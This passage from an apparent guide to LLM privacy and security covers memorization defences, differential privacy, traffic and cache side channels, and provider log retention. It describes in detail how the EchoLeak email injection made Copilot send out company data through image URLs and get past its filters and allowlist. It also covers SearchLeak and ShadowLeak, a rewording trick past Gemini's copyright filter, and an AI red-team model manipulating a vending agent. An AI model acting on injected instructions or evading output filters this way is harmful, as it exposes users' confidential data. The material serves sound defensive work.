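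The safest assumption is that anyone who can send prompts to the model may be able to read anything in its training data. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights is in an even stronger position, because they can bypass the shop's filters and request limits. The checkpoint and its backups therefore need at least as much protection as the most sensitive ticket in the training set.

A company can restore some of the separation by training a separate adapter for each group of people with the same access rights. This could work for five departments that each have their own files, but not for a help desk where each customer should see only their own records.

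### Cleaning the data before training

Removing duplicate documents takes little work, and it helps because models reproduce repeated text much more often. But it doesn't remove details repeated across different documents. If a customer has written 40 different tickets, all 40 stay in the training data, along with 40 copies of the same email address. The limit on tickets per customer that protects against poisoning also reduces this repetition.

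The team should also remove secrets from the training text. Secret scanners find access keys well but miss many passwords that customers typed into ordinary sentences. When the team finds a live credential, it should delete the text and replace the credential, so that the leaked one no longer works. Personal facts such as a medical diagnosis can't be replaced this way.

Names and addresses are harder to remove. Furukawa and Oprea ran their data through Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding and masking personal data. It left nearly half of the locations unmasked and mislabeled some medication doses as dates of birth. Training on the cleaned data also made the model less useful. When a task required personal details the user had just supplied, such as editing an email, it often wrote a placeholder instead. It gave a usable answer in only 64.3% of the medical cases and 84.8% of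 the legal ones, compared with 100% without cleaning. Replacing each detail with a realistic invented one should avoid the placeholder problem, but would still leave any details the tool missed.

### Output filters and unlearning

An output filter checks the model's reply before the user sees it. After several requests from Ahmed and colleagues, Google's filter caused Gemini 2.5 Pro to return empty replies with a notice about reciting copyrighted material. They got around the filter by changing the settings and the wording of the request. Asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet for shorter replies was enough to avoid further refusals.

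Filtering the help desk's replies is easier than filtering out all copyrighted text, because the system can identify the logged-in customer. It can block any reply containing an email address, phone number or order number that doesn't belong to that customer or to the shop. This is worth doing, but it won't catch a leaked complaint about someone's illness or a phone number written out in words.

Unlearning means changing a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. The sure way to do this is to retrain the model without the data, but that is expensive for a large model, so researchers look for shortcuts. Szep and colleagues tested one called UnDial, which further trains the model to give lower probability to the words it should forget. UnDial reduced leaks more consistently than differentially private training and with less loss of quality, although differential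 privacy did better in some tests.

That result does not show that UnDial can carry out a deletion request. Szep and colleagues trained the model to suppress one set of names and measured leaks of other names, so they tested whether it leaked less in general, while someone who asks for deletion wants their own record removed. Tests of whether a record is gone are also poor. A 2025 position paper by Thaker and colleagues, cited in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026), calls unlearning benchmarks weak measures of progress. Since fine-tuning can bring back suppressed text, a model that no longer answers a direct question may still have the answer in its weights. For a legally binding request, the team should plan to retrain from the last checkpoint that never saw the record.

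### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the finished model. Let *M* be a training method that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible finished models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger guarantee, and δ (delta) is a small extra probability allowed above the limit. Suppose ε is 2, so e² is about 7.4, and δ is small enough to ignore. Let *S* be all the models that would reveal a certain customer's phone number when asked. If the chance of getting such a model without the customer's ticket is one in a million, the ticket can raise it to at most 7.4 in a million. If the chance is already 10%, perhaps because the number is easy to find elsewhere, the limit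 is 74%. The guarantee is therefore strongest for details that nobody could otherwise guess. It also limits membership tests. A test that wrongly flags 1% of records outside the training data can identify at most 7.4% of the training records, compared with the 19.8% that the window-based test achieved.

The usual method changes ordinary training in two ways. At each step, the program calculates how each example would change the weights and scales down any change above a fixed size, which is called clipping. It then adds random noise to the total, so that the result looks much the same with or without any one example. Clipping reduces quality only slightly, but it isn't enough on its own. In Noor and colleagues' experiment, clipping without noise delayed leaks in some models but raised extraction from Gemma-3-1B at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%.

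With both steps and ε = 5, Noor and colleagues recovered none of the planted values in 9,600 attempts, even those with 50 copies. This result is better than the formal guarantee, which covers only one training example. For *k* examples, ε becomes *k* times as large. A customer with five tickets in a dataset trained at ε = 2 is therefore protected only at ε = 10, where the factor is about 22,000. For a value with 50 copies at ε = 5, ε becomes 250 and the guarantee is meaningless, so a stronger attack might succeed.

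The protection reduced accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma-2-2B and from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama-3.2-1B. These losses may be larger than necessary, because Noor and colleagues used the same settings for ordinary and private training, with 64 examples per step. Private training works best with far more examples per step, since the noise then matters less.

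Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, shows how much performance a model loses to differential privacy when specialists choose the settings. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model with differential privacy from the start, using more than 500,000 sequences per step. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ and compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy, and with the much older GPT-2.

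| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training text and found no memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorized some. Sinha and McKenna (2025), announcing the model in *VaultGemma*, put its quality at about that of non-private models from five years earlier. It fell furthest behind Gemma 3 on general knowledge, as one would expect from a training method that limits what a model can learn from any one passage.

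VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna point out that the model can still learn a fact that appears in many sequences, and that protection per user is better when each record clearly belongs to someone. Each of the shop's tickets clearly belongs to a customer, so the shop should treat all of a customer's tickets as one unit.

The guarantee also covers only the training stage that used it. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, they recovered 45.8% of the values with 50 copies. Private fine-tuning does not protect text that the base model had already memorized. A team told that a model is "differentially private" should ask what ε and δ are, what counts as one record, and which training stage the guarantee covers. Google has released the components it used for VaultGemma in an open library, so teams don't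 have to write the method themselves. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes the library.

### Keeping the records out of the weights

For most teams, the simplest defence is to keep sensitive records out of training and retrieve them when a customer asks, using that customer's permissions. The program has to check those permissions before it passes any records to the model. If the model receives every customer's orders with an instruction to use only the right ones, it can still reveal one customer's data to another.

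Retrieval restores ordinary access control if it is implemented properly. If the shop deletes a record or withdraws a permission, the change takes effect at the next search. The service can also log which records it used for whom. The retrieved text still needs protection, because an attacker may extract it through prompt injection and the service may store it in its logs. But each exposure is limited to the records retrieved for that request.

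It also suits the task better, since a customer wants to know where a parcel is today and two-year-old tickets don't contain that information. Fine-tuning is mainly useful for teaching a style or a procedure, which doesn't require real customer data. To get replies in its own tone, the shop could have its staff write a few hundred example answers to invented complaints.

Some tasks, such as recognising a new kind of refund fraud, depend on patterns across many sensitive records. A team could train a separate model for this and give access only to the fraud investigators, who are already allowed to read all of those records. If the team might later offer the model to customers, it has to decide before training to use differential privacy that treats each customer's records as one unit, because the guarantee can't be added to a finished model.

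## EchoLeak: an email that made an assistant leak company data

Retrieving records with the user's permissions stops one user from reading another's data through a model, but it doesn't help when a stranger's text reaches the model together with data the user is allowed to see. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files, had this weakness until May 2025. An outsider could have obtained confidential data by sending an employee one email and waiting for the employee to ask Copilot a question.

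Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, built a working demonstration of the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and it became public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' account of the attack. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, and adds the relevant passages to the model's context. Emails from outside the company arrive in the same mailbox, so Copilot can retrieve them along with internal documents.

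The attacker first has to get Copilot to retrieve the email. Many retrieval systems turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A short email on one subject is close to few questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on many everyday subjects, such as staff leave, and repeated the instructions in each. Microsoft hasn't published how Copilot's retrieval works, but with this simple approach, Copilot fetched the email for questions on various topics.

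Copilot was instructed to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it in a web address on the attacker's server. It then wrote an answer that included an image at that address. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee's browser requested the image and sent the data to the attacker's server as part of the address. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

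Copilot had a safeguard at every stage.

| Stage | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Copilot retrieves it beside internal documents | Access rights | The employee was allowed to read all of them |
| Copilot writes the answer | A filter that removes links to outside sites | The filter missed a less common way of writing links and images |
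| The browser displays the answer | A list of domains from which images may load | A Teams service on the list would fetch any address it received |
| The employee reads the answer | References to the sources used | The email contained an instruction not to mention it |

Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. An ordinary mail filter would have had little to catch either, since the email had no malicious attachment. Dependency scanning doesn't apply, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers have no version to check or update.

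Microsoft deployed the full fix on those servers in May. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025) based on public sources, reports that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content. It also mentions new options to keep outside communications out of Copilot's answers in some situations, but reports no change to the Teams service.

Microsoft said in its advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to the public record reproduced in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). The second score is lower mainly because it excludes effects beyond the vulnerable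 component.

### Why a model doesn't separate instructions from data

EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions into something the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or a tool description, rather than writing to the model as in a direct injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

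To a model, the developer's instructions *I*, the user's question *Q* and the retrieved documents *D* form one sequence of tokens. The model writes its answer by calculating

P(next token | *I*, *Q*, *D*, answer so far)

for each token in turn. *D* has to affect the result, because a summary that ignored the email would be useless. Developers want *D* to change the content of the answer without changing the task, but the calculation has no separate input for commands, so that distinction rests on training alone.

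Security engineers often compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form. Sending the command and the form text to the database separately stops SQL injection for every possible input, because the database fixes the command's structure before it processes the text.

David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection because the comparison leads engineers to expect an equally complete fix. Filtering, training and marking all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that language models lack. David C prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy", a confused deputy that nobody can fully repair. A team can make attacks rarer and less harmful, but if it can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted databases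 without protection, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches from AI features.

### Three conditions for a leak

Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind on a major AI product, but the programmer Willison (2025) considered it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison argues that such leaks need all three parts of a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three in the employee's files, the attacker's email, and images that loaded automatically.

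A team can use these conditions to review a design, although the easiest one to remove differs between products. A company could stop its internal assistant from reading outside email or from loading anything from the internet. The help desk has to read untrusted text from customers and reply to them, so an attacker can send a complaint and receive the answer. The shop therefore has to limit the private data, so that the context for each reply contains only that customer's records.

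The three conditions apply only to leaks. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-Red, a model it trains to find prompt injections, on a vending machine run by an AI agent in its office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of one item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order, and neither required private data to leave the system. Protecting against this kind of harm requires limits on the tools, such as the help desk's 50-euro limit on refunds.

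### Controlling outgoing data

The list of permitted image domains should have stopped EchoLeak. It failed because it included Microsoft's own domains, one of which would forward requests to any address.

A year later, researchers got data out of Copilot in much the same way. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained a search request, which Copilot also followed as an instruction. Copilot searched the victim's mail and wrote an answer containing an image. A filter meant to turn the image into harmless text ran only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already loaded the image. This time the permitted server was Bing, whose image search fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2026-42824 in its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

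Web developers knew of both mistakes long before language models existed. A filter has to act before the browser displays anything. A list of permitted servers has to be based on what each server does as well as who owns it, because any server that fetches addresses on request can forward stolen data.

The help desk can avoid most of this by displaying the model's replies as plain text. If a reply needs a link, the model can give the number of a help page and the surrounding program can insert the address. The model then cannot put a customer's details into a web address. In theory it could still leak information through its choice of page, but a choice among 128 pages carries only seven bits, about as much as one typed character.

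Monitoring outgoing traffic may miss these attacks. During an EchoLeak attack, the company's network monitor would have recorded a browser contacting Microsoft Teams. In ShadowLeak, a similar attack that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, an email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send data from a connected Gmail account to an attacker's address. Matsuoka points out that the request came from the provider's side, so the victim's company might have had no trace of it on its own machines. A company that buys an assistant should therefore ask the provider for logs of outgoing requests. If the provider has none, the company can switch off web access whenever the assistant is connected to a mailbox.

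### Retrieval permissions

Per-user permissions limit how much one attack can steal, and they worked in EchoLeak, where Copilot retrieved only what the employee could read. Varonis notes that the attacker effectively inherits the victim's access to company data, so old mistakes in file permissions become more serious. An employee may never have noticed that they could open the salary folder, but an assistant that searches everything they can access will find it.

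Copilot did not check who had written the text. Reddy and Gujral propose that an assistant should answer from internal sources by default, use outside material only when the user asks for it, and avoid mixing the two. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also make the assistant less useful. If an employee asked whether a project was on schedule, the answer would leave out a supplier's email announcing a delay. The rule also needs careful labelling, because outside text looks internal once a colleague forwards it or pastes it into a report.

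David C cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. At the help desk, a staff member who can see every order might press the button to draft a reply to a complaint. Under this rule, the service would still run the search with the permissions of the customer who wrote the complaint. Hidden instructions in the complaint could then reach only data that the customer could already see.

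### Classifiers and training

EchoLeak shows why classifiers struggle with indirect injection. "Please send the figures to this address" is a normal sentence in a business email, and it becomes an attack only when an assistant acts on it. Ravia says there are few good collections of real attacks for training classifiers. David C warns against blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A classifier is still useful as a lightweight first layer that stops crude attempts and logs them. Defenders may also spot an attacker practising in the log, although someone with their own Copilot subscription could practise out of the victim's sight.

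Developers also train models to resist injection. GPT-Red learns by attacking defender models that are learning at the same time. It is rewarded when an attack works, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting and finishing their original task. In scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1, an older model, 84% of the time, while human testers succeeded in only a small share of them. OpenAI then trained its newer models on these attacks. The success rate of one technique, which imitates the model's own reasoning, fell from over 95% against GPT-5.1 to under 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general capability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

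The table gives attack success rates that developers published for their own models in 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, those for the later Claude models from The Decoder, those for GPT-5.6 Sol from Help Net Security, and those for GPT-6 Sol from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
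| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
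| GPT-5.6 Sol | Several tests with developer tools and browsing | under 3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% |

Opus 4.6 never failed in coding, but attacks succeeded in most of the graphical scenarios by the 200th attempt. A single figure for "resistance to prompt injection" therefore means little without the type of task and the number of attempts. As with a clean acceptance test, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, and that limit applies only to scenarios of the same kind.

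GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, but an assistant that reads outside documents mostly faces indirect ones.

### Planning before reading untrusted text

Some designs accept that the model may follow a malicious instruction and limit the harm this can cause. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, is the best-known example. It uses two models and an ordinary program. The first model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short piece of code. The second model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. The program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

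Suppose a staff member asks the help desk's assistant to look up the order mentioned in a complaint and draft a reply. The first model plans three steps: extract the order number, look up the order, and write the draft. Text in the complaint can't add a refund step, because the plan was finished before any model read it. But it can still supply a false value, such as another customer's order number. The rules have to prevent this, for example by allowing a lookup only if the order belongs to the person who wrote the complaint.

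CaMeL's planning alone would not have stopped EchoLeak. The employee asked an ordinary question, and the plan would have been to search, summarise and display the result. The second model would have read the attacker's email along with the internal documents and could have put the image into its summary. The system would also have needed a rule that text drawn from private documents must not cause a request to an outside server.

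*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) reports that an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Seven percentage points is a modest loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the wording of an attack. The loss is greater for tasks that can't be planned in advance, such as "do whatever this email asks". Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that the rules miss.

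### How far better models will solve the problem

The case for relying on better models has become stronger. Willison noted in August 2025 that 23.6% of Anthropic's 123 test attacks on its browser agent had succeeded before the company added safeguards. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browsing scenarios. That was a different test, but the change is too large to dismiss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. If OpenAI's results are typical, this progress barely reduces the number of tasks that models complete for users, which no redesign can match.

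Progress has not been steady, though. Researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula concluded from Anthropic's own documentation that the earlier Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Mythos 5 nevertheless did better than Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's test, with 2.6% against 5.5%, so results depend on the test. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of the same one repeated. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built around long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in such results.

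A low success rate also protects less than it seems to when attacks take little effort. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, an attacker who tried 1,000 different emails could expect about 29 to work. The real number could be much lower or higher, because attempts are not independent. If they were, Opus 4.6's rate would have risen from 17.8% to almost 100% long before the 200th try, so some scenarios evidently resisted every attempt, but an attacker needs only one that doesn't. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

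Defences built into a system's design can fail too, as the two image leaks in Copilot show, but engineers can find the cause, fix it and write a test that keeps it from coming back. Resistance learned in training can change with the next model, and the customer may not find out until an attack works. A resistant model may well be enough protection for an assistant that summarises public web pages. If an assistant reads a company's mail, its designers should assume that some injection will eventually work and limit what the injection can reach.

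The help desk's team can test this by putting an invented secret into one dummy customer's record, sending complaints with harmless test instructions from another dummy account, and checking whether the secret turns up in a reply or an outgoing request. The team should repeat the test many times and after every model update. It should also run the test once with the model replaced by a stand-in that follows every instruction it reads. If the secret still doesn't get out, the protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

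## Prompts exposed in network traffic and stored logs

EchoLeak depended on a model that followed a stranger's instructions. A prompt can also leak when the model works as intended, because other people can watch the connection, share the server or read what the service stores. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) could often tell what a conversation with a model was about from its encrypted traffic, without decrypting it.

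### What encryption leaves visible

Most chat services stream their answers, which means they send each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as the model has produced it. TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses, hides the content of these messages but not their timing or their length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + *C*,

where *C* is a small constant. If a help desk streams "Your refund is on its way" one word at a time, an eavesdropper can work out the word lengths 4, 6, 2, 2, 3 and 3. Many sentences fit that pattern, but a long answer produces hundreds of such numbers. The gaps between messages add information, since some services produce predictable words faster than surprising ones.

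In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs models for other companies, then began adding random text to each message to disguise its length. McDonald and Bar Or tried to infer only the topic, which requires less detail and can work even when a service sends several tokens at once.

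The researchers chose one topic, whether money laundering is legal, and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted replies. They then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the topic and tested them on 20 versions left out of training.

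The score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100% and guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text puts all 17 above 98%, but its results show only 12 above that level.) Message sizes alone were usually enough to identify the topic. Google's Gemini models scored between 82% and 84%, possibly because Google sends many tokens at a time.

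### Finding one conversation in 10,000

In real traffic, hardly anyone is asking about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. If *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags,

precision = *r* / (*r* + 10,000 × *f*).

The projected precision was 100% at 20% recall for 17 models, and also at 50% recall for eight of them. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the study, concludes that a government agency or internet provider could reliably identify people who ask about a sensitive topic.

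The data doesn't support that much confidence. Several models have a projected precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations would produce:

0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 / 2,340) ≈ 0.105.

A projected 100% therefore seems to mean no false alarms in a test of roughly that size. The actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.13%, and at that rate, with 20% recall, only 1.5% of the classifier's alarms would be correct. The topic was also unusually narrow, since all 100 prompts asked nearly the same thing and would get similar answers.

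Even 1.5% would be useful to some attackers, because it is about 150 times better than picking conversations at random. An attacker who watches the same person for months could also combine many weak signals. The classifiers kept improving with more training data, so a well-funded eavesdropper might do better than the two researchers.

### Padding and other fixes

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each streamed message, in a field named "obfuscation". Mistral uses a similar field.

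On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this padding lowered the best-known attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the attack impractical after this change. That is plausible despite the high score, because at the 10,000-to-one ratio, each additional false alarm per thousand conversations adds ten false alarms for every real target. Sending five tokens at a time lowered the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 98.2% to 94.8%, but it worked much better for most other models tested. Inserting fake messages had a similar effect and doubled or tripled the traffic.

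Other research suggests that traffic can reveal more than a conversation's topic. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of building a chat application and found that only one gave full protection. Their attack recovered an average of about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations. They counted a reconstruction as successful if its meaning was at least 50% similar to the original, so the attack often recovers the gist rather than the exact words. The attacker must first use the same application to collect sample conversations and their traffic.

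*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) describes a test closer to the help desk, because the researchers ran openly available models on their own server. From the replies alone, they sorted prompts into six categories, such as summarising or writing code, with 67.4% accuracy, against 16.7% for guessing. They also identified, with about 85% accuracy, which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing. Accuracy was still 54% to 59% when they ignored all message sizes, so padding would not hide an agent's work completely. The study did not test the padding that commercial providers now use.

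A team that rents a model should check which connection the padding covers. OpenAI's padding is on by default, and developers can switch it off to save bandwidth, according to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*. But it protects only the connection between OpenAI and the shop's server. The shop has to protect the connection from its server to the browser itself. The help desk can do this easily because staff read each draft before sending it, so they don't need to see the words appear one by one. The server can send the whole reply at once, padded to the next multiple of, say, four kilobytes.

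### Copies of a prompt after it arrives

Encryption in transit protects a customer's complaint only until it reaches the server. The text may then be copied into the web server's log, the ticket database, an error-tracking service, a tool for monitoring model quality and the model provider's systems. Each copy has its own readers and deletion date. The team often creates some of these copies by accident, for example when an error report includes the full failed request.

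For a rented model, the provider's rules depend on the feature. OpenAI listed these in November 2026 for developers who build on its models:

| What OpenAI stores | For how long |
|---|---|
| Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it |
| Replies from its Responses interface, unless the developer turns storage off | At least 30 days |
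| Saved conversations and uploaded files | Until someone deletes them |
| Cached calculations from a prompt | Up to 24 hours |

OpenAI offers approved customers "zero data retention", which keeps their text out of the abuse-monitoring logs and turns off storage of replies. It does not cover saved conversations, uploaded files or fine-tuning. OpenAI still keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child abuse, and it can withdraw the option from a customer for particular models after written notice. If the model calls an outside MCP server, that server's operator decides how long to keep the data it receives.

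A court can override all of these periods. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. As Willison notes, this included temporary chats and the output of paying developers, which OpenAI had previously deleted after 30 days. The court refused within days to narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. TechRound reports that the duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, so for more than four months OpenAI had to keep its records of chats that users deleted.

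The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. The *Times* had asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million but argued that 99.99% of the transcripts had nothing to do with the case (The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025)). OpenAI wanted to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations. On 5 January 2026 a district judge upheld an order to hand over all 20 million logs in anonymised form (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026)). In March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

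Anonymising a log removes the account name, but people also describe themselves in what they type. A deletion setting describes only what the provider normally does. A court order, a thief or a careless employee could still expose any text that someone has stored, so the shop should remove details the model doesn't need before it sends a prompt to anyone.

### Caches that customers share

Providers also keep prompts indirectly, by storing the intermediate results a model computes from them. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first word, which is slow if the prompt is long. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions, so servers reuse the stored results when a new prompt starts with exactly the same tokens. The reply then starts sooner, and an attacker can measure the difference.

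Suppose a customer writes "My order number is 48213" and the server stores it in a cache shared by all users. An attacker sends the same sentence with each possible first digit, sees which reply starts fastest, and then moves on to the next digit. If the cache can match text one digit at a time, the attacker needs at most 50 guesses instead of 100,000. Real attacks take more work because many caches match only larger blocks of text and network delays force the attacker to repeat measurements.

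*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven of the 17 providers tested in autumn 2024 shared a cache among all their customers. At least five providers made changes after hearing about the problem. OpenAI now says that it doesn't share prompt caches between organisations. Anthropic says the same in *Prompt caching*, and that on some platforms it also separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, it separates them only by organisation.

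An intermediary can undo this protection. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested three providers directly and through OpenRouter, a gateway that gives its customers access to many providers through one account. None of the three shared cached text between accounts when customers connected directly. When OpenRouter used its own credentials, the providers treated all its customers as one organisation. Groq then reported cached text in all the tests between different customers, and OpenAI did so in 4.8%. Fireworks doesn't report cache use, but its response times revealed the sharing. When customers supplied their own provider keys, Fahey found no sharing.

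Like OpenRouter, the help desk sends all its customers' requests to the model through a single account, which belongs to the shop. If the shop runs its own model with vLLM, a common program for serving models, it can add a secret value called a `cache_salt` to each request. Only requests with the same value can share cached results, so using a different value for each customer prevents customers from sharing them.

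Complete separation slows the server, because it has to process the shop's standard instructions again for each customer. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, found that defences of this kind raised the typical wait for the first token by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters. Their alternative keeps the shared cache but detects when many different guesses start with the same text, then delays the replies so that they look uncached. This made three known attacks little better than guessing, though it doesn't protect against the first few guesses.

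A simpler option is for the help desk's program to put the shop's instructions first, then the logged-in customer's number, and then the customer's records and message. All customers can share the cached instructions, but their prompts differ from the customer number onwards, so no cached text from that point on can match another customer's prompt. This works only if the program inserts the number itself and the cache requires an exact match from the first token.

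### Confidential computing

Ordinary cache separation protects customers from each other, but Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells private access to models, points out that it assumes the server's operator can be trusted. Confidential computing is meant to remove that assumption. The processor runs the model in an isolated environment and encrypts its memory, so that even the operator's administrators should not be able to read prompts.

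The customer needs a way to check that this environment is real. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software requests an attestation, a statement that the chip signs with a protected key. The attestation contains a hash of the software that started in the environment. If the hash matches a version the customer trusts, the customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only that environment can decrypt it.

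An attestation proves that a genuine chip started a particular program, but somebody still has to examine the program's code for mistakes and check that it doesn't copy prompts into a log. The attestation also doesn't hide the size and timing of the replies.

Apple built Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, around these limits. The service handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the server software for outsiders to inspect, and a device sends its request only to servers that can prove they run a published version. The servers delete the request after answering, and Apple's staff have no remote login they could use to read it. Companies that want similar protection for their own models can rent machines with confidential-computing features from cloud providers.

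An attacker with physical access can defeat some of this hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail on servers with Intel and AMD processors. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Because the processor encrypted the same data at the same address identically each time, they could recover secret keys, including ones used for attestation. With an attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. An outside hacker would rarely have this access, but the operator does, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the operator. A buyer should therefore still ask who can physically reach the machines.

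### How much the help desk should log

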